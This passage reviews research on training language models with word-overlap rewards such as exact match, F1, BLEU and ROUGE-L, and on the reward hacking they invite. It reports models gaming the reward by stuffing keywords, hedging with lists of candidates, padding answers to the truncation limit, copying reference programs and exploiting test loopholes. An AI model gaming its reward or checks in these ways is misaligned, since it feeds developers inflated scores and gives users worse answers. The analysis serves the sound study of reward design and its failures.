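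Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match gave GRPO too little to learn from. GRPO sampled five outputs per question, and early in training only about 4.6% of answers matched exactly. If all questions were equally hard, Bay and Yearick's formula implies that about 79% of groups would contain five failures and produce no update. Late in training, when about 21% of answers matched, the share would be about 31%. Differences in difficulty would raise both shares. F1 can separate these failures by giving some of them partial credit. The researchers did not record how often all five rewards were equal, but updates were smallest in the exact-match runs.

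Most of the gap came from missing answers. Before training, the agent failed to give a valid answer in more than 70% of episodes, usually because it reached the 8,192-token limit. After training, the agents still left 22.8% of multi-step test questions unanswered with the exact match reward, 12.7% with F1 and 5.0% with the floor. They did best when they finished after two searches, where their answers matched 38.6% of the time with exact match, 37.8% with F1 and 34.1% with the floor.

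The exact-match agent was therefore about as good as the others when it answered, but it answered less often. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in agents trained on F1. In the small agent's longest run, training on exact match first reduced searching, but the agent later made nearly as many searches as before training. At the end, 37% of its training episodes had no valid answer, compared with about 1% under either version of F1.

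A better explanation here is that exact match scores wrong and missing answers equally. This agent initially searched too long, and exact match gave it no credit for stopping unless its answer was correct. F1 gave partial credit for many wrong answers, and the floor rewarded any well-formed answer. Training compares each reward with a baseline, so a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer has much the same effect as Xu and colleagues' penalty of 0.1 for a missing one.

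The floor can raise the reward without improving the answers. In the longest run, it produced the highest peak training reward, 0.358 compared with 0.314 for plain F1, but a slightly lower peak exact-match rate, 20.5% compared with 21.9%.

### Why studies disagree about F1 and exact match

F1 beat exact match for R1-Searcher and the very small agent but lost in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Model size does not explain the disagreement, because 7-billion-parameter models appear on both sides. The lack of a reward for answering does not explain it either, because the very small agent trained on plain F1 had no such reward and did not collapse. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that F1 loses when it leads models to avoid answering, and that nobody yet knows how to predict when this will happen.

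Shorter training may partly explain why the small agents didn't develop a similar collapse. Xu and colleagues trained for 600 steps, and their F1 run was stable for the first 250. Jayadas and colleagues made their main comparison within the first 180 steps, and their longest run stopped at about 310. Their steps were also smaller, with 64 questions each instead of 512.

Choosing the best checkpoint also hides temporary failures. The test accuracy of one small agent trained on F1 fell sharply between steps 130 and 190, but its reported score came from a better checkpoint. Comparing the models at a fixed step could have given a different result. Jayadas and colleagues also chose checkpoints using the same test questions they reported scores on, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

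The training method probably affects how much F1 can help. GRPO runs can lose the training signal when every output in a group gets the same score. Xu and colleagues used PPO with one output per question, so their exact-match runs did not have this problem. Their larger models also found correct answers much more often. For both reasons, F1's partial credit was less useful to them, but the risk of collapse remained.

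### Padding is not the same as listing

An overlong answer can be a single answer with padding, such as "Vincent Novello was born in London, England", or a hedged enumeration, such as "London, England or Genoa, Italy". Both pass containment and fail exact match, so an answer's length and scores can't show which of the two the model has learned.

Those scores do, however, put an upper limit on how common successful lists are. A list that passes containment by including the reference cannot also pass exact match, so the share of such lists cannot exceed the difference between the two scores. For the small agent trained on F1, the limit is 0.370 − 0.305, or 6.5% of answers. It is 4.6% when training uses the floor and 2.9% when it uses exact match. These figures also count full sentences, fuller names and answers with any other extra words, so the true share of successful lists is probably lower.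 They leave out lists in which every candidate is wrong.

The untrained agent's limit was 5.4%, so F1 training could have added some lists. But the agent also found many more correct answers after training. Among answers that contained the reference, the share with extra text fell from about 37% before training to 18% after F1 training and 10% after exact-match training.

Xu and colleagues' length figures do not settle the question either. F1 rewards adding a second candidate that is more than half as likely to be correct as the first, so short lists could account for some of the extra length. But F1 also gives partial credit to an answer with an added middle name or unit that would make it fail exact match, so answers could get longer without any hedging. The paper does not break down the extra words. Hedged answers were rare in the SanSi experiment, but the reward there was not a string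 match.

Sun and colleagues come closest to reporting listing directly when they say that their agent wrote long answers to increase its chance of including the right one. They do not show any of these answers, so the agent may have been listing candidates, copying search results or explaining too much. None of the four papers on search agents discussed in detail here counts the candidates in each answer or gives an example of a learned list.

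An uncertain agent scored by containment still does best by listing several answers, but the agents had little encouragement to discover this. Sun and colleagues' prompt asks for an answer without detailed explanation and gives "Beijing" as an example, which should make lists rare at the start of training. A fairly easy way to test whether agents learn to list would be to train one with containment as the reward and count how many different answers it offers as training continues.

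## When do models learn to stuff keywords?

Keyword stuffing means inserting words because they raise the score, whether or not they serve the text. It is easier to study than listing because software can check every output for a given word. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which the company rewarded a small model for using an arbitrary word and recorded how quickly the word spread. Engineers at TikTok have also reported that a search system learned to add keywords even though no one had deliberately created the incentive.

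### A hidden reward for one word

Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Most prompts asked for a short piece of writing that met a list of conditions. One asked for five sentences about the benefits of exercise, all in lower case and without commas, with the word "energy" at least twice. Software checked the conditions, and the share that the output met was normally the visible reward. A hidden reward, which the prompt never mentioned, was 1 if the output contained a chosen word such as "silver" and 0 otherwise. The training reward combined the two:

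combined reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

The hidden part of the reward is a containment match whose reference has nothing to do with the task, and w is its weight. If w is 0.2, adding "silver" contributes 0.2 to the combined reward, which therefore rises unless the visible reward, weighted at 0.8, drops by 0.25 or more. A text about exercise can usually include one extra word with a smaller drop than that.

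### Common words spread sooner

To test whether a word's initial frequency matters, Prime Intellect dropped the conditions and asked for a story about an ancient forest. It ran the training separately for each of six words.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
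| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

When training stopped after 100 steps, "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories, and the share was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays this kind of hacking but doesn't prevent it.

The delay is expected because the model is seldom rewarded for a rare word at first. If each step used 128 stories, the first batch would contain "forgotten" about ten times, while fewer than one batch in five would contain "Tuesday". Rewarding a word makes the model more likely to use it, so later batches contain more examples and the growth speeds up.

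However, the frequencies of the rarest words are imprecise. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 stories, with "Tuesday" appearing in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. Differences that small could be due to chance, and they can't explain why "Tuesday" took more than twice as long as "copper".

How well a word fits the story may matter too. A forest story can easily include a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding "copper" hardly changed the model's other words. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model wrote. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect describes this as a shift from fairy tales towards adventure stories with more specific details. A reader would struggle to notice this stuffing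 in a single story, because the surrounding text has changed to suit the word.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that how often a model hacks at the start of training is not enough to predict when hacking takes over. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a loophole in the tests, and noted when at least half of a model's outputs exploited it. Models that used the loophole more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. Models tended to reach it sooner when more outputs were sampled per problem, as one would expect if they first have to find the loophole by chance.

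Deng and colleagues also found large differences between runs with identical settings. The median time from five runs differed on average by 24% from the median of five others. Prime Intellect reports a single figure for each word, so only the large gaps in its table mean much.

### Tasks that are already solved or out of reach

Prime Intellect then kept the writing prompts and the word "silver" the same, but changed how it calculated the visible reward.

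| How the visible reward worked | Its value during training | Steps until half of the outputs contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the output met every condition | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest condition counted | 1 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the output met any condition | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all conditions | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven conditions | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

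"Silver" spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model, and next fastest when the model had already solved it. In both cases, every output gets the same visible reward, so only the hidden reward distinguishes them. With w at 0.2, if every output fails the task, those with "silver" score 0.2 and those without it score 0. If every output succeeds, the scores are 1 and 0.8. Because GRPO rescales rewards, even a w of 0.01 would produce the same advantages.

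When the visible reward varies, an output without the word "silver" can still receive a higher combined reward than one with it. For example, an output that earns 0.9 on the task and omits "silver" has a combined reward of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for one that earns 0.6 and includes it.

Prime Intellect's explanation is that a task the model can still improve on competes with the hidden reward. This fits the extremes of the table better than the middle. The average over all conditions rose further during training than the average over seven, so it should have delayed the spread of "silver" for longer, but the word spread 19 steps sooner. The gap between 51 and 58 steps could easily be chance if runs vary as much here as they did for Deng and colleagues, but the gap between 38 and 77 is more convincing.

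Research on coding gives some evidence that models learn shortcuts when tasks are too hard. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, found that a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program instead of writing its own. If none of the model's own programs work, the copies may be the only outputs that earn a reward. The researchers switched to a stronger model, but it also found some shortcuts.

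The evidence on easy tasks is mixed. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that easier programming problems made hacking slower and less common, even when training ran twice as long. Those problems presumably still left the model something to learn, unlike the writing tasks on which it scored full marks from the start.

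Two apparent safeguards backfired in Prime Intellect's experiments. The first was a condition that no word could contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver". Models learned to include "silver" more readily with this condition. Prime Intellect attributes this to the condition limiting how far the visible reward could rise. The penalty for breaking the condition was also smaller than the reward for including "silver". If the visible reward averages ten conditions and w is 0.2, the penalty is 0.08 and the reward is 0.2.

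The second was an instruction not to write about "metals or metallic colors". Hacking took off at step 41 with the instruction and at step 64 without it. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it took off at step 53 with the instruction and at step 66 without it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made the models more likely to write "silver", which would give the training more examples to reinforce.

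### A query rewriter in a video search engine

Prime Intellect planted its hack in a very small model. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that arose by itself in the pilot of a 7-billion-parameter model at TikTok. When someone searches after watching a video, the model uses the query and the video to write a more specific query of up to 30 tokens. The search engine uses this rewrite as an extra ranking signal.

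Nobody can write down the correct rewrite, so there is no reference text. The engineers instead calculated the reward with the relevance model that the search engine already used, which gives a query and a video a score from 0 to 1. They averaged its scores for three groups of videos: those that users tended to click (P), those that users saw but ignored (N), and five random ones (R). The original reward was

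P^1.1 / N × (P / R)^0.05

so a rewrite did well if it matched the clicked videos better than the others. For each search, the model wrote 30 rewrites, and the software paired the two with the highest rewards against the two with the lowest. Training on these pairs used an extended form of DPO.

The pilot model learned to append clauses that named several things the user might want. In an invented example, if someone has just watched a phone review and searches for "apple", the model might rewrite the query as "apple phone review or laptop prices or pie recipe". The relevance model slightly favoured shared words, and clicked videos typically covered more possible intents than ignored ones. The extra keywords therefore raised P a little and left N almost unchanged. A 5% rise in P alone increases the reward by about 6%, which can be enough to put a rewrite among the top two of 30.

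The length limit created a second loophole. The relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens of a rewrite, as it would in the live search engine. If a rewrite reached the limit, the software cut it off and had the remaining text scored, so the model that wrote it was not penalized for failing to finish.

The reward figures improved throughout. The engineers tracked the overall reward, P, and P divided by R, but all three came from the same relevance model and rise with P, so the engineers could not use them to tell a better query from one with more keywords. The problem showed up in two measures outside the reward. The average length rose gradually from week to week, and the share of rewrites cut off at the limit rose sharply.

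Wen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by two penalties:

min(25 / length, 1)^0.05 × (0.98 if the rewrite was cut off, otherwise 1)

The penalties are mild. A complete rewrite of 30 tokens loses 0.9% of its reward, and one that the software cuts off loses 2.9%. Hitting the limit still increases the reward if the extra words raise P by more than about 2.6% and leave N and R unchanged. To test the penalties, the engineers trained the model twice on the same week of data and compared the results on the following week.

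| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Rewrites cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Average score for clicked videos (P) | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Overall reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

The penalties reduced the problem, although more than a third of rewrites still hit the limit. P rose, which is odd if hedging had been raising it, as the engineers proposed. Hedged rewrites may have scored higher than the model's other attempts without being the best it could learn to write, or the difference may be chance, since the comparison reports only one model of each kind. The engineers inferred the mechanism from the model's behaviour and report no measurement of the relevance model's bias towards shared words. It is also unclear how much the hedged rewrites harmed searches.

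The later production system used a new version only if all three reward measures improved and the length, cut-off rate and two measures of the model's uncertainty stayed within set limits. Over five months, this rule rejected four of 20 weekly versions, three of them for falling outside those limits.

The incident shows that developers can end up rewarding word overlap without choosing an overlap metric. It is not direct evidence about ROUGE or BLEU, because the reward was a learned model.

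### Stuffing under string-matching rewards

There are few documented cases of keyword stuffing under ROUGE. The closest are summaries from Paulus and colleagues' model that ended with stray words such as "In" and "And". Clearer cases come from rewards that check for specific words.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models to satisfy conditions that software can check. One prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer must also be at least 972 words long, include "interview" five times, and use the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model's answer, as printed, repeats those five words in bold over and over and never attempts the calculation.

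An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, a test of such conditions, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat responses. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a bonus or deduction based on a reward model's score for the whole response. Training with this adjustment gave 86.1 on IFEval and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, which recovered most of the AlpacaEval 2 loss but gave up about half of the IFEval gain.

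String checks can also teach a model to leave words out. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for an explanation of some code without using any word more than five times. The trained model answered only "config". Across five model set-ups, training raised the average score for meeting conditions from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while an LLM judge's rating of the responses fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The ratings fell most for conditions about individual words, which were the hardest for the models to meet before training. This is consistent with Prime Intellect's finding about tasks that are out of reach.

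A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve the smallest model's response quality, the model's score for meeting conditions rose only from 22.2 to 23.0. With the usual weak penalty, the score had risen to 41.4.

Yoon and colleagues found a similar trade-off in OLMo 3, a family of publicly released models. In all three pairs they compared, the version with further reinforcement learning met more conditions but answered the requests less well. That training also included other tasks, so string checks may not be the only cause.

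The nearest case to a keyword-recall reward is *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to name the emotions in video clips. Its metric matches the model's words against a list of labels and ignores synonyms, so extra words could add a match and near-duplicates were not penalized. The model learned to write long lists of redundant emotion words. Lian and colleagues stopped this by multiplying the reward by the ratio of labels to words whenever the model wrote too many words. The metric fell only slightly, from 68.39 to 67.79, so most of the extra words had contributed little to it.

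A length penalty was less successful in *MaskSearch* (2025), which rewarded a search agent for the share of the reference's words that appeared in its answer. The agent first padded its answers with irrelevant text. When the researchers penalised length, it listed candidate answers within the shorter limit.

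## Why did BLEU work as a reward in one study while ROUGE did poorly in another?

Two studies from 2025 trained language models to write chatbot answers that overlap with a reference, and they reached opposite conclusions. Chang and colleagues used BLEU as the reward and got models about as good as those they trained with a reward model. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues) used ROUGE-L, and an LLM judge rated its models lower after training than before. The two papers share an author, Yapei Chang, and both used GRPO on Qwen2.5 models. The evidence suggests that the results differed mainly because of what the models could already do and who wrote the references, rather than the choice between BLEU and ROUGE.

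### Does BLEU agree with people's preferences?

Chang and colleagues started with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two chatbots' replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The data contained no references, so the researchers had several language models write them. They then checked how often users had chosen the reply with the higher BLEU score.

| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
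|---|---|
| Always choose the longer reply | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper gives the larger reward model's score as 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results section. The 77.6% is probably correct, because it appears beside the smaller model's score. If so, BLEU was 3.4 points behind the larger model rather than 1.4. The test used 889 prompts, which gives each figure a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU was close to the reward models in either case.

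BLEU's agreement depended on the references. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72%. With references from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a much stronger writer, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the replies, and agreement was only 69.5%.

ROUGE-L matched users' preferences about as often as BLEU did when both used one reference from Claude, so this test gives no reason to expect ROUGE-L to be a worse reward. But the test was easier than training, because it compared replies from two different chatbots, whereas GRPO compares several replies from the same model, which are usually more alike. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE was no better than chance at comparing summaries from their best model.

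### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts from a public dataset. People had written 45% of the reference answers, and language models had written the rest. The researchers ran each starting model on all the prompts and trained it on the 5,000 where its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The two Qwen models were base models, which had learned to predict text but had no official training as chatbots. The Llama model had first been fine-tuned on the 50,000 references, because it could barely handle chat prompts otherwise.

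The table shows average scores on four sets of chat prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU gave the 7-billion-parameter model most of the improvement that a reward model did, and the 3-billion-parameter model a little over half. A fast implementation of BLEU scores an answer about 48 times as quickly as the smaller reward model.

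As a control, the random reward gave each answer a random number between 0 and 1. Earlier researchers had found that random rewards improved some Qwen models at mathematics, apparently by bringing out skills the models already had. Here, the random reward barely changed the larger model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains from BLEU must have come from information in the score.

The control does not show which information mattered. In one example, the untrained model responded to a request for headlines about bio-energy with an unrelated programming exercise and a few characters of Korean. BLEU would give such an answer a very low score, but so would a simple check for language, length and topic. Chang and colleagues did not compare BLEU with a reward based on such a check, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what a chatbot's answer looks like.

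They did test the answers for factual accuracy. Their software extracted individual claims, searched the web for evidence and counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it. The table shows the share of supported claims in answers from the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Fine-tuned on references | Trained with reward model | Trained on BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (current facts) | 57.2% | 56.0% | 63.9% |
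| LongFact (long factual answers) | 82.6% | 81.6% | 84.9% |
| AskHistorians (history) | 48.4% | 45.0% | 49.4% |

The model trained on BLEU did best on all three sets. On a combined score that also rewards making enough supported claims, it led on the last two sets and was level with the reward model on FreshQA. Some of the leads are small, and the test covered only 400 questions. A high share of supported claims also doesn't mean that the answer is right. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka but each gave a different birth date, and the software rejected all three dates.

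Two of the paper's co-authors then compared 120 pairs of answers, each with one from the model trained on BLEU and one from the model trained with the reward model. They had not set up the task or seen any outputs beforehand, and they did not know which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second co-author may have slightly preferred the other model's answers. The result supports the claim that the models were similar, but it is weak evidence that either was better.

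*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a much larger gap. A Llama model trained for the paper with a strong reward model scored about 13 points higher on open-ended tasks than Chang and colleagues' Llama. The comparison used finished models from separate projects, so differences other than the reward may have contributed.

### Training on ROUGE-L

Li and colleagues trained the official chat versions of Qwen2.5, at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on about 29,500 prompts from three datasets. The references were answers by Reddit users in ELI5, documents from Wikipedia and other websites in LongForm, and the output of an older OpenAI model in Alpaca.

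The PrefBERT study compared four rewards. ROUGE-L measures an answer's similarity to the reference by shared words, and BERTScore measures it by numerical representations of words. The third was a reward model with 3 billion parameters, which does not use a reference. The fourth was the study's own scorer, PrefBERT, a network with 150 million parameters that predicts a quality rating from an answer and its reference. It was trained on about 19,000 rated answers.

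GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors graded answers to 150 prompts on the same scale without knowing which model wrote them. These are the results for the larger model:

| Training | GPT-4's score | Human rating | Words per answer | Repeated word pairs | Answers with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 4.69% | 28.9% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 8.59% | 21.9% |
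| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 4.55% | 24.0% |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 4.18% | 66.8% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 4.34% | 81.3% |
| Fine-tuning on references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 8.29% | 16.0% |

(Markdown is the notation for headings, lists and similar formatting.)

Training with ROUGE-L lowered the score GPT-4 gave by 0.22 but raised the human rating by 0.10. The human averages are not reliable enough to interpret such a small rise. PrefBERT's overall human rating of 3.36 is lower than its ratings on all three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. If we average the three dataset ratings instead, ROUGE-L falls slightly below the untrained model, at 3.20 against 3.27, so the safest conclusion is that people saw little change.

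The answers did become more repetitive, and Li and colleagues describe them as generic. When asked to categorise three AI technologies, the model trained on ROUGE-L defined each one instead of categorising them. The modern chatbot's answers became less useful but remained readable, unlike the broken sentences that Paulus and colleagues saw with ROUGE-L in 2017.

The smaller model's GPT-4 score fell more, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore. The human evaluation did not include this model.

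GPT-4 and people disagreed most clearly about training with the reward model. With this reward, the larger model's answers reached the 1,024-token limit by step 60, and the finished model wrote 710 words on average. GPT-4 gave these answers the highest score of any trained model, while people rated them well below the untrained model's. The model trained on PrefBERT did well with both GPT-4 and people, although its answers also had a recognisable style. Asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, it described the founder of a furniture marketplace, while the untrained model described a film actor. The paper praises the first answer for its depth but does not check which description is true.

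### Possible explanations

The two studies differed in almost every part of the design:

| | BLEU study | ROUGE-L study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Base models and a lightly tuned Llama | Official chat versions |
| References | People and language models, from instruction datasets | Reddit users, web documents and an older language model |
| Prompts | The 5,000 on which the model had the lowest BLEU | About 29,500, not selected for difficulty |
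| Judge | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4, which also saw the reference |

The choice of metric seems to explain little of the difference, because both studies also tried BERTScore and its results differed in the same way. In Chang and colleagues' study, training with it led to an average score of 44.2, the same as BLEU with the same five references. In Li and colleagues' study, it lowered both models' scores.

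BLEU may still be somewhat better than ROUGE-L. When Chang and colleagues rewarded the harmonic mean of the two, the model averaged 41.6, compared with 44.2 for BLEU alone. This combined reward is the closest they came to training on ROUGE-L, and it still improved the model by about seven points. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a speech model with BLEU, METEOR or one of three versions of ROUGE. Each reward gave the best result on its own metric, usually while lowering scores on the others, and BLEU had the best average. But the tests were all text-comparison metrics like these, so they don't show which model gave the best answers.

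Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L gave too weak a signal, because the average reward rose by only 0.05 during training. But GRPO rescales rewards, which should prevent that problem. ROUGE-L more likely did poorly because small differences in its score between two competent answers mostly reflect wording, and the rescaling amplifies those differences.

Selecting difficult prompts helped BLEU considerably. Chang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts at a time, chosen by how low the starting model's BLEU was:

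| Prompts | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| Easy (high initial BLEU) | 33.4 |
| Medium | 38.8 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Hard (low initial BLEU) | 45.3 |

The starting model scored 34.3, so training on easy prompts achieved nothing. If a model's answers already resemble the references, it can learn little from BLEU except the exact wording. A tuned chatbot's answers may already resemble the references on many more prompts than a base model's. But training on random prompts still raised the score by more than six points, so selecting prompts was not essential.

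*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in a separate test at Huawei, using 10,000 randomly chosen prompts with references from GPT-4o mini. BLEU raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on five benchmarks from 11.6 to 31.6, while a random reward raised it only to 12.6. A reward model did better, at 37.3. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and called BLEU a noisy reward, so they had no reason to make BLEU look good.

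The starting model probably matters more. Chang and colleagues' BLEU training raised the 3-billion-parameter base model to 33.8, still below the 39.6 that the chat version scored on the same benchmarks before Li and colleagues trained it with ROUGE-L. The Llama model, which had already trained on the references, also gained only three points from BLEU, compared with ten for the larger Qwen model. A direct test would be to train the base and chat versions of one model with the same overlap reward and references, but none of these studies did that.

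A chat model can still improve when word matching is part of the reward. In Jiang and colleagues' own method, a language model lists the reference's key points and picks out the keywords for each, about 15% of the text in total. Half of the reward compares the sequence of keywords in the output with the sequence in the reference. It divides the number of matches by the length of the longer sequence, so repeating a keyword too often lowers the score. The other half comes from software checks of style, such as length and formatting. This reward raised the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.0 to 46.4 and the 3-billion-parameter version from 29.3 to 36.4, though the style checks may account for part of the gain.

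Different judges are a less convincing explanation. GPT-4 graded Li and colleagues' answers against the reference, which should have favoured a model trained to resemble it, yet the score fell. GPT-4 may have exaggerated the harm to the larger model, since people saw little change, but it is less likely to be the only cause of the much larger fall in the smaller model's score.

### Learning to imitate the reference writer

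An overlap metric gives full marks only for the reference's own words, so it rewards a model for predicting how the writer of the references would answer. On this view, training on overlap improves a model if the writer's answers are better than the model's and makes it worse if they are worse.

One way to test whether overlap rewards teach imitation is to compare them with fine-tuning, which trains the model directly to predict each word of the references. If they do, the two methods should move a model's quality in the same direction.

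| Starting model | Before training | Overlap reward | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base (Chang and colleagues) | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base (Chang and colleagues) | 30.1 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lightly tuned (Chang and colleagues) | 29.1 | 32.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base (Jiang and colleagues) | 11.6 | 31.6 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base (Jiang and colleagues) | 9.6 | 23.8 | 26.7 |
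| Qwen2.5-3B chat (Li and colleagues) | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat (Li and colleagues) | 3.21 | 2.62 | 2.57 |

The overlap reward is BLEU in the first five rows and ROUGE-L in the last two, and each study uses its own scale. For Chang and colleagues, the table shows fine-tuned models trained for as many steps as the BLEU models. After a single pass through the references, the larger fine-tuned Qwen model scored only 40.0, which made BLEU look better by comparison.

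Fine-tuning on the references and reinforcement learning with an overlap reward changed performance in the same direction every time. With good references, fine-tuning did about as well as training with the BLEU reward or better, so BLEU's success does not show that reinforcement learning was necessary. With the references in the ROUGE-L study, fine-tuning harmed the larger model far more than training with the ROUGE-L reward did. Reinforcement learning selects among answers the model already writes, which limits how much the model can learn from a poor reference. Fine-tuning makes every word of the reference more likely, including its mistakes. The fine-tuned model sometimes responded "I don't know" or avoided the question, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to casual Reddit answers.

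The style of the answers fits this interpretation too. ROUGE-L training made the larger model's answers shorter and more repetitive and reduced its use of markdown, and fine-tuning changed all three in the same direction. The average length fell from 194 words to 182, close to the references' average of 185. (This also suggests that the reward was the F1 version of ROUGE-L, because recall alone would have encouraged much longer answers.)

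The smaller model provides further evidence, because the damage depended on who had written the references. The table shows GPT-4's scores by dataset.

| Training of the 1.5B model | Reddit answers | Web documents | Older language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 2.26 | 3.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.66 | 1.98 | 3.04 |
| BERTScore | 2.34 | 1.86 | 3.05 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.18 | 2.15 | 3.33 |
| PrefBERT | 4.10 | 2.96 | 3.89 |

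All three methods that reward resemblance to a reference answer lowered the model's scores most on Reddit questions, where its answers had been best before training. PrefBERT used the same references without this effect, presumably because it was trained to predict ratings and could give a high score to an answer that differed from the reference. The pattern does not appear in the larger model, whose score fell by about 0.2 on every dataset when ROUGE-L was the reward.

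Imitation does not explain everything these models learned. After BLEU training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word that appears in less than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from Qwen's original training. Similarly, 70.6% of answers began with "Sure!" after training with the reward model.

A better writer is also not always a better source of references. When Chang and colleagues repeated the BLEU training with references from different language models, they got these averages:

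| Writer of the references | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References from the small Llama model worked almost as well as Claude's, while Gemini's barely improved on the starting score of 34.3. Length may be the reason. Gemini's answers averaged about 670 tokens, compared with 300 for Claude's, and the training software stopped the model after 512. Against a 670-token reference, BLEU's brevity penalty leaves a 300-token answer with about 29% of its score and a 512-token answer with about 73%. The reward therefore strongly encouraged the model to keep writing until the software cut it off. The paper does not test this explanation, but if it is right, developers would need references that are both good and realistic for the model to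 match.

### Rewarding similarity to a software patch

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used an overlap reward to teach Llama 3.3 70B to fix software bugs. The model receives a bug report and the full contents of the relevant files, reasons about the problem, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The training software compares this patch with the one the project's developers accepted. A patch in the wrong format earns −1, and any other earns a similarity score from 0 to 1.

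The score comes from a standard function in the programming language Python. It finds the longest stretch of text that both patches contain, then looks for further matches on either side of it, and calculates

similarity = 2 × length of matching text / total length of both patches

This has the same form as F1 and closely resembles ROUGE-L with equal weights for precision and recall. That similarity is another reason to doubt that ROUGE-L's formula caused the poor results with chatbots.

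Wei and colleagues could measure success without comparing wording, because SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and a patch counts as a fix if the patched program passes its tests. They also trained a version with exact match as the reward instead of the similarity score, keeping the penalty for a wrong format. The table shows results when the model was told which files to change and had one attempt.

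| Training | Patches in the correct format | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

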